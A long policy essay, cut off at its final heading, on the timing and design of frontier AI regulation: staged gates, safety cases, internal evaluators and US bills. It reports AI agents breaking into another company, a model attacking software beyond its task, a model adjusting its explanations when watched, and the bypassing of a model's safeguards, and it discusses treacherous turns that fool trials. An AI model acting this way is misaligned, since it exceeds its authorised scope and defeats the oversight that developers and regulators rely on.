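If governments wait until they know what the dangers are, companies will keep training and releasing models, and will set the pace and direction of development themselves. Many people conclude that governments should wait because an early rule can change a product and still miss the danger, as the Audio Home Recording Act did.

### The case against early rules

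Lawmakers who act early have to guess what AI will become, and even experts guess badly. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected the FrontierMath test problems to resist AI for several years at least. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, when earlier models had managed 2% (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*). Tao underestimated AI and others have overestimated it, so poor forecasting isn't a reason to prefer either acting early or waiting, but it is a reason to be wary of any rule that works only if one particular forecast is right.

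*A Moving Target* (Leicht, 2025) describes how EU lawmakers kept writing the AI Act around the technical approach of the day. They first wrote rules for finished applications, then added compute thresholds for general-purpose models, but the shift to longer reasoning soon undercut those thresholds. Leicht, who works on AI policy, admits that he would not have a strong answer if the US government asked him for an ideal comprehensive law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek released R1 a few months after the veto, and Winter and Bullock point out that the final training run for its underlying model apparently cost less than $6 million.

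Early lawmakers may also worry about the wrong danger. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), an essay by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of early steam trains. Officials feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the real danger of boiler explosions.

Mistakes like these would matter less if lawmakers could correct them quickly. But according to Winter and Bullock, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Rules that took years to negotiate also gain defenders. Groups that had campaigned for the EU's AI Act objected when the European Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it would revise the Act, which had not yet fully taken effect.

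Early rules can protect large companies from competition. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in testing and legal fees. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. If the small companies give up, more of the economy will depend on a few models, and a flaw in one of them will affect more people.

Delaying a technology can also harm people, although nobody can identify which ones. Winter and Bullock think that heavy regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants would have avoided. Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed product liability might be extended. That is a problem for people who would rely on lawsuits instead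 of early rules, because the prospect of lawsuits was enough to discourage invention. Even so, Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) models two competing lines of research and finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios.

### AI as a normal technology

The case for waiting is stronger if AI changes society slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's economic and social effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI will matter little.

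"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Even when methods improve suddenly, adoption takes time because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so infrequently that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

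Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, partly because it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep organisations cautious, which would give regulators time to deal with each dangerous use as it appears. For instance, after automated trading apparently contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new measures that can halt trading.

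Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, instead of restricting who can build powerful AI. This includes early warning systems, better-defended hospitals and power grids, and protection for whistleblowers. They call many of these policies "no regret" because they would help however AI turns out. They also object in principle to limits on people's freedom that rest on contested beliefs about superintelligence.

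Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), concedes that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since a criminal can use a capable model without first reorganising a company. For misuse, the argument depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful about cybersecurity, because software that finds vulnerabilities far faster than people can has been freely available for years and became a standard defensive tool. They also note that the US government once restricted encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, then relented, and encryption made online banking possible. But they admit that the federal government has done little to build resilience.

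The break-in at Hugging Face gives this view some support, because the company's defences locked out the attacking agents a week before OpenAI realised the agents were its own. But Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, not developing it, and these agents were still in a developer's test. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not delay an accident at the company that builds the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue one objective over a long time would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's agents did no catastrophic damage, but they were effective enough to break into another company.

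### What a decision to wait is worth

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows when it is better to let a system go ahead. Suppose a new system would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 20% chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 100.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, if nobody can stop or undo the harm | 20 − 0.2 × 100 | 0 |
| Hold the system back for one period, learn the truth, release it if safe | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
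| Release now, if people can stop the harm after one period at a cost of 10 | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (10 − 10) | 16 |
| Run a small trial, then release the system if safe | 1 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 | 8.8 |

The trial in the last row brings a tenth of the benefit in the first period and risks a hundredth of the harm.

A government that puts off making rules is in effect choosing to release the system now. Releasing now is the best choice in the table if people can stop the harm, and the worst if they can't. Holding the system back requires a rule, or a cautious company, before anyone knows whether the system is dangerous.

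In practice, people might stop the harm only some of the time. Releasing now is then worth 16 times their chance of success, so it is better than holding the system back only if that chance is above one half. The chance could be high for a model that one company runs on its own servers and watches closely, but it is close to zero if the danger is what strangers might do with published weights.

The risk of irreversible harm doesn't always justify delay either. If the chance of danger were 5% instead of 20%, releasing now would be worth 15 and delaying would be worth 9.5. With these payoffs, delay is better only when the chance of danger is above about 11%.

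The value of the trial depends on how reliably it detects dangerous systems. Suppose it misses half of them. Out of 100 systems like this one, 80 are safe and 20 are dangerous, and the trial catches 10 of the dangerous ones. Of the 90 that pass, 10 (11.1%) are dangerous. Releasing a system that has passed is then worth 10 − 0.111 × 100, or about −1.1, so it would be better not to release it. A pass justifies release only if the trial misses fewer than about 44% of dangerous systems.

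If a system recognises the trial and behaves well until it is over, the trial could miss every dangerous case. A pass would then leave the risk at 20%, and release would be worth −10. A regulator who trusted the trial would expect the whole plan to be worth 8.8, but it would actually be worth −9.2. Releasing the system immediately would have been better, since that is worth 0 even if nobody can stop the harm.

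### Does time reveal the danger?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a fuller version of this choice. In their model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of these sectors can't switch back.

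Nobody knows at the start whether this disaster will happen, but each year without it makes it less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the disaster is coming, and that if it is, it would take ten years on average to appear. After ten years without it, the chance that it is still coming falls to about 8%, and after twenty to about 3%.

A planner who wants the best result for society switches a sector to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is

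chance a disaster is coming × its rate of arrival × chance of being unable to switch back × size of the lasting loss.

The planner adopts the technology first in the sectors that would suffer least from a disaster and goes slowly, speeding up only when a disaster has become unlikely. Without regulation, companies adopt it too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If that isn't feasible, governments could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

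Their most surprising result is that when the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology should generally spread more slowly, though the opposite can be true at first. One reason is that the possible damage grows with the technology. If people discount the future at 5% a year, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year is worth 50 today if it grows by 3% a year, and 100 if it grows by 4%. The other reason is that with faster growth, more of the technology's benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. Fast progress is therefore a reason for caution in this model, although people who want governments to hold off usually cite it in support of their view.

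The model assumes, however, that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which only real use reveals harm. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Using it everywhere in the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2 but reveals whether it is harmful. If people can stop using it when it proves harmful, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54, for a total of 0.34, so the initial expected loss is worth accepting to learn this. If they can't stop, the total is −0.38.

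Both assumptions are probably right about some dangers. Schools will learn how AI affects pupils mostly by using it, whereas a laboratory can measure how well a model hacks. Neither assumption fits a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to act against people. Years without incident would not be evidence of safety, and a regulator who relied on either assumption would become more confident as the danger grew.

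Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and ask readers to interpret them with caution. They also assume that the planner controls the whole economy, so no rival country adopts the technology while the planner waits. And they assume that the technology does damage only in sectors that use it, which leaves out the case of an AI model that attacks outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

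### Acting on incomplete evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, much like Collingridge's. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for stronger evidence.

Kolt and colleagues point out that the case for intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. Closing a border does the most good at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least, and achieves little once the disease has spread. The same reasoning applies to a model whose developer is about to publish the weights.

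Leicht looks for signals that a government could use to judge when it knows enough to act, and finds none that he trusts. Chip purchases are an early signal but not a very informative one, because the same chips can run almost any kind of AI. Nobody could have used them to predict the shift to reasoning models. Effects on jobs and economic growth are much clearer, but a sudden improvement in AI could do harm before it shows up in the statistics. He concludes that comprehensive rules are premature and also opposes a moratorium on rules, since governments might have to act at short notice.

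Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that governments don't have to choose between a bad early rule and no rule, because legislators can change a rule when they learn more. They compare waiting for certainty to letting pollution continue unchecked before cleaning it up. Their argument is a good answer to people who think governments get only one attempt, but it is weaker against the worry that bad rules last, because they accept that governments rarely revisit their rules. A law could expire after a few years unless the legislature renewed it. That would make mistakes easier to remove, though companies would also know when to focus their lobbying.

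### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock would have governments avoid heavy rules for now but greatly increase their ability to make good ones. They call this radical optionality, and it rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that companies will develop transformative AI within ten years. This means AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
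2. People are deeply uncertain about what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how best to handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait for the technology to arrive before they begin.

The fourth assumption separates this view from simply waiting. If an agency needs three years to hire experts and set up secure testing, but a clear warning comes only one year before it has to act, it must start preparing two years before the warning. Winter and Bullock think this justifies almost any spending on preparation, even if the money for a given measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, because the cost is tiny compared with what is at stake. They are much less willing to slow innovation, partly because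 new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is reassuring about typical technologies, but it includes few that could have caused irreversible global harm.

They would begin by collecting information. Developers would publish what they can safely disclose and report more sensitive facts to the government in confidence, and independent auditors would later check both. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

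Their other measures include:

- legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law
- a permanent, well-funded government body to test models, and support for independent testers
- detailed security standards to prevent the theft of weights
- higher pay and faster hiring for technical staff, and a reserve of outside experts whom the government can call on in an emergency
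- definitions that an agency can update, instead of fixed thresholds in a statute

They also want Congress not to block state AI laws before it has decided what should replace them. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. An early version of the ban would have lasted ten years.

This programme overlaps with much of resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades and would probably reject the first assumption, but they also favour transparency, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore support the same first steps. They still disagree about measures that would help in one future and do harm in another, such as encouraging companies to publish their models' weights.

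The programme largely lacks a way to stop a dangerous system. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents or companies it dislikes. The fear is reasonable, but a government could end up with excellent information about a danger and no clear authority to act on it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had to impose interim controls under a power it had apparently never used before.

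The legal scholar Hadfield (2026) doesn't think existing legal methods will be enough for transformative AI, partly because outsiders can't buy a frontier model and take it apart as they could a car. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, she proposes a register that could help the government learn about the dangers. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested each frontier model and what they know about its risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard.

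Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered, much as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work. If the government suspended a registration, those businesses would have to stop using the model, so the register would also serve as an off-switch. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should apply when a business runs a model only internally. A suspension wouldn't affect anyone who ignores the law.

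### The California and New York laws

California and New York have already taken part of the first step. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers of frontier models to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. Leading companies were already writing such policies voluntarily. The laws mainly change what happens afterward: a company can no longer quietly drop its policy, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation for not following it.

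The laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one. Neither would have shortened the roughly three months before Anthropic noticed its models' first break-in, even if that incident had been serious enough to count. California goes further on internal deployment by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of how they assess the catastrophic risks from using their own models.

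Winter and Bullock support these laws but think a federal law would be better, since states generally can't store and use highly sensitive reports as securely as the federal government can. They also criticise SB 53's whistleblower protection for covering only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. An engineer who came across a danger while doing other work might not qualify, although other Californian laws protect employees who report a crime or a breach of regulations.

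Both laws fit radical optionality because they place little burden on developers and leave most later choices open. For the same reason, they do little to control a model, since a developer can publish a weak policy, follow it and still release the model.

### Which decisions can wait for better advice?

Future AI systems might help governments make better rules, which would be another reason to wait. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. Waiting for good AI advice on a decision makes sense if the problem arises late and the options stay open in the meantime.

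Some problems will arise before AI systems can give good advice on how to prevent them. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power. In other cases, the opportunity to act disappears early. Countries might agree to share the resources of space while none of them knows who will get there first, but a country that is clearly ahead has much less reason to agree.

By this standard, a government can postpone deciding how to tax the profits of companies that don't exist yet, but it can't postpone deciding whether to let a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, because the developer might publish them before better advice arrives. It also can't wait for AI advice on how to check whether AI advisers are trustworthy, since it would have to trust them to use the answer.

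## How do staged rules work, and where do they fail?

Staged rules divide the decision to build and use a model into several smaller decisions. A government has to settle what the developer must show before each step, who will judge the evidence, and what happens if it falls short, but it doesn't have to know years ahead whether a future system will be safe. So far, companies have written most of these rules themselves, and they can change them. Several proposals in Congress would put officials in charge.

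### Five gates

No country has a complete set of gates, but the proposals of 2026 add up to roughly this one:

| Gate | What someone measures | Who would decide | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Planned compute, security for the weights, results from smaller models | A licensing agency | The run does not start |
| During the run | Dangerous abilities in saved, partly trained versions | The developer, unless an agency overrules it | Training stops until the developer fixes the problem |
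| Before internal deployment | Skill at hacking, sabotage and AI research, and how well the company can contain the model | Evaluators inside the company who report to an agency | The model stays in a sealed test environment or gets fewer permissions |
| Before release | Whether outsiders can misuse the model despite its safeguards | An agency, using its own testers or independent ones | The developer holds the model back or releases a restricted version |
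| Before wider access | Incidents and attempted misuse among the first users | The same agency | Nobody new gets access, and the first users may lose theirs |

A failure does the least damage at the first gate, since the developer hasn't yet paid for the training run and there are no weights to steal. But the evidence is also weakest there, because the developer has to predict the model's abilities from those of smaller models. Tests during training provide better evidence if they are frequent enough. If a rule required a test each time total compute doubled, the last two tests in a 90-day run at constant speed would fall on day 45 and day 90, with half of the training between them.

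The gate before internal deployment probably matters most for preventing loss of control. Once a model passes it, staff give the model real work, access to their systems and, increasingly, a role in building its successor. The two later gates mostly protect against misuse by customers.

### GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's gates

OpenAI's staged rules are part of its Preparedness Framework, which sorts a model's dangerous abilities into levels. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should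 be.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, was Critical. Reuters reported that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. This is roughly how a gate before internal deployment should work, because OpenAI restricted the model without waiting for proof. But OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, so it is hard to tell how much the framework achieved on its own. Axios reported that month that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the gate was changing as Astra approached it.

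On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. Two days later, the company began releasing it, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users and other customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities. Reaching the policy's highest level therefore changed what most customers could do with Astra but didn't keep the model from them. That may have been a reasonable decision, but it depends on the refusals holding up, and researchers had got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

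Whether a model passes a gate can depend heavily on which test the gate uses. Astra looked safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in one test and more dangerous in another. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's own tests of how models use a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a misaligned result 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a different test, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of its simulated runs, a pre-release Astra attacked software outside its task that other programs relied on, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web.

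Both results could be accurate, since ordinary computer use differs from a hacking exercise run without the usual safeguards, but a regulator would have to decide which one counted. OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes recognised when it was being watched and adjusted its explanations, though it struggled to hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

OpenAI's release gate did stop the next model's release. In late September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company held back a product it presumably expected to sell well. But OpenAI still has the weights, and the public cannot check what a company does with a model it has not released.

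### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports instead.

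Amodei himself says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for pausing would seldom be met. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar escape clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run even though its policy apparently did not require it to. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. OpenAI's handling of Astra, by contrast, was arguably looser than the 2025 framework. In both cases the outcome depended mainly on what the company's leaders thought at the time, and leaders can be replaced or change their minds.

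### Safety cases and evaluators inside companies

In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough in particular conditions. A developer might argue that a model can't escape its test environment, that it could but has no tendency to try, or that monitoring would catch it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest.

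Requiring a safety case moves the burden of proof to the developer, who knows most about the model. A fixed list of tests does this less well, because it covers only the dangers officials thought of when they wrote it. Britain required offshore oil platform operators to write safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

Safety cases can also become a formality. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades. A developer whose last five models caused no disaster might make the same assumption about its sixth. The assumption would be even less justified for a model that behaves well only while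 it is weak.

Someone outside the company therefore has to check the argument, and they need to see more than the company chooses to send. In September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Amodei now wants a law requiring it (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his other proposals: risk assessments before training and internal deployment, government power to block unsafe models, safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing, and a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor.

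Evaluators with what Amodei calls "employee-like access" could have noticed the messages that agents were exchanging at OpenAI in May, weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI's own staff saw some of the activity and let it continue, so embedded evaluators also need a duty to report outside the company and an official who can act on their reports.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies may become reluctant to challenge them. US regulators had examiners working inside the largest banks for years before the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2009 report for the New York Fed, the economist David Beim found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between AI companies would reduce this problem, though each new evaluator would need months to understand the company's systems.

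### Three bills

Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main condition | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Developers undergo evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
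| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal use and before release | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | The regulator, by refusing approval | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| Automated AI research | The regulator may limit how fast capabilities or inputs grow, and require human oversight | No direct limit | Disclosure and audits |

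The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would cover a case like Hugging Face. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, so the wording may still change.

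Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing system. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a joint bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. That version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later modifications as well as in the original run (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). This partly addresses the complaint that thresholds miss compute used after the first round of training. The July text also lists a model evading its developer's control among the risks it covers (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

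Trahan revised the bill in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she was adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

In October, Politico published a weaker industry alternative, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to revise it after safety advocates objected. Amodei's November proposals include the blocking power that critics wanted.

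For now, the federal gates are mostly voluntary. An executive order from June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal and external auditors. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Officials can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is much harder to check whether the auditor can see everything relevant. The accord also does not legally oblige a company to act on what the auditor finds.

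### What would 18 months of delay cost?

The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would apply almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. One way to judge that delay is by how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months.

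| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | What a 16-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7-fold | 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks |
| Four months | 23-fold | 362 hours, or about nine working weeks |
| 89 days | 71-fold | 1,141 hours, or more than half a working year |

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by the spring, so these tests can't confirm that the trend is continuing. Task length also doesn't measure danger, since one model could do months of harmless accounting while another might write something destructive in ten minutes. The table does show that the agency would be writing standards for models quite unlike the ones its staff could test at the time.

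Similarly, OpenAI went from its first model at its own High level for cybersecurity to its first at the Critical level in about seven months.

The 18 months would also start only when the bill became law. If the new Congress passed it in June 2027, most of it would apply from December 2028. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, assuming everyone voted. The Democrats will have at least 259 and 56. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus yet on what a final law should contain.

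The delay gives an agency time to hire the experts and write the standards it needs, but some measures could start sooner. A duty to report incidents requires little more than an office to receive the reports, and evaluators could start work inside companies before the standards are complete.

### Levels that nobody can measure

A staged rule works only if someone can tell when a model has reached the threshold that triggers it. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. One way for a model to reach it is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI could confirm that a model had met this criterion only by letting the rapid progress continue for that long.

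If a developer can't show that a model is below a capability level, the usual remedy is to treat the model as if it had reached that level, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. This would make some harmless models expensive to release, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

Regulators can also set the gate below the level that worries them. Suppose a measurable ability doubles every four months, a developer tests for it every three months, and each test takes a month to analyse. The ability could double between one test and the results of the next, so regulators would have to set the gate at half the dangerous level, or lower still if the tests tend to underestimate models. Setting this margin is straightforward for an ability such as exploiting known software flaws, which can be counted. It is hardly possible for a tendency to deceive, which has no agreed scale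 and which a capable model might hide.

### Gates placed only at release

Requiring examination only before release would not have covered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on an internal research model. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups asked the Senate to require examination before internal deployment as well, which the SAFE AI Act would do.

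Even that might have come too late here, because the agents were still taking a test. A law that lets companies test a model freely until they start using it would not cover the stage when this attack happened. The gates before and during training should require safe testing conditions, such as real isolation from the internet and staff who must stop a run after an alarm.

Release gates can also fail because the agency doing the evaluations is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI can't block a release, and if it can't keep up and misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

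If five developers each released one model a month and each evaluation took one team six weeks, CAISI would need seven teams to keep up. With four teams, it could finish fewer than three of the five evaluations each month, and the remaining models would pass by default. The assumed release rate is reasonable, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The remedy is to reverse the default, so that a model cannot advance until the agency approves it. Delays would then cost developers money, so they would probably lobby for the agency to have more staff. They might also lobby for it to approve models faster than it should.

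### Competition

A company that is three months ahead of its nearest rival loses half its lead if it alone pauses at a gate for six weeks, but keeps all of it if the rival pauses too. This is the strongest argument for replacing company policies with law, and explains why some companies ask for regulation.

A national law doesn't bind foreign rivals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who train their models partly on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. That is probably true to some extent, but copying explains only part of China's progress. The argument is strongest for a short delay, because over several years Chinese companies would have more time to catch up on their own. A longer delay would make an international agreement more important.

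Gates might also protect the companies that are already ahead. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views on safety, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but not for controlling the officials who could shut it down. A high threshold, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ operations, spares small firms most of the cost. Publishing the reasons for each decision and allowing appeals in court would give some protection against biased officials, but a blocked model should stay blocked during an appeal.

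### Research between the gates

Gates work only if AI doesn't advance too far between one and the next. That becomes doubtful when AI systems do the research. Using its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude also writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems.

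An independent test had less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI systems seem much better at running experiments than at judging the value of the results. If their judgment improves, progress between gates could speed up suddenly.

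Amodei's remedy is a waiting period before a new model can be used for research on its successors. Anthropic now applies a 14-day wait to any new model that advances the frontier, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the period. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

To see the effect of the wait, suppose a new model takes 120 days of research to build its successor, and each successor builds the next in half the time, so the next three take 60, 30 and 15 days. Suppose also that no useful work happens during the wait.

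| Waiting period | Days until the fourth successor | Most new models per year, even if research takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | No limit |
| 14 days | 281 | 26 |
| 60 days | 465 | 6 |
| 90 days | 585 | 4 |

Anthropic's 14 days would slow this process only a little. The longer periods matter more, because they set a minimum time between generations however fast the research becomes. But the previous model could keep working during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter. A developer could also make many small improvements and claim that none advanced the frontier. To prevent this, the rule would have to count improvements together, much as the FRONTIER Act counts later training towards its threshold.

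The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities directly, or limit the inputs to research. California's governor has recommended something similar. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes a power to cap how much compute a company uses for AI systems doing AI research. Inspectors could check compute use more easily than who came up with an idea. But like a limit on training compute, the cap would have to keep falling as AI systems became more efficient.

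Wiblin thinks that AI systems might start doing essentially all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027, and that limits must be in place within three to nine months. This is an early estimate, and the Kirgis experiment gives some reason to doubt it. If it is right, almost everything in the SAFE AI Act would arrive too late.

### Laws that wait for a trigger

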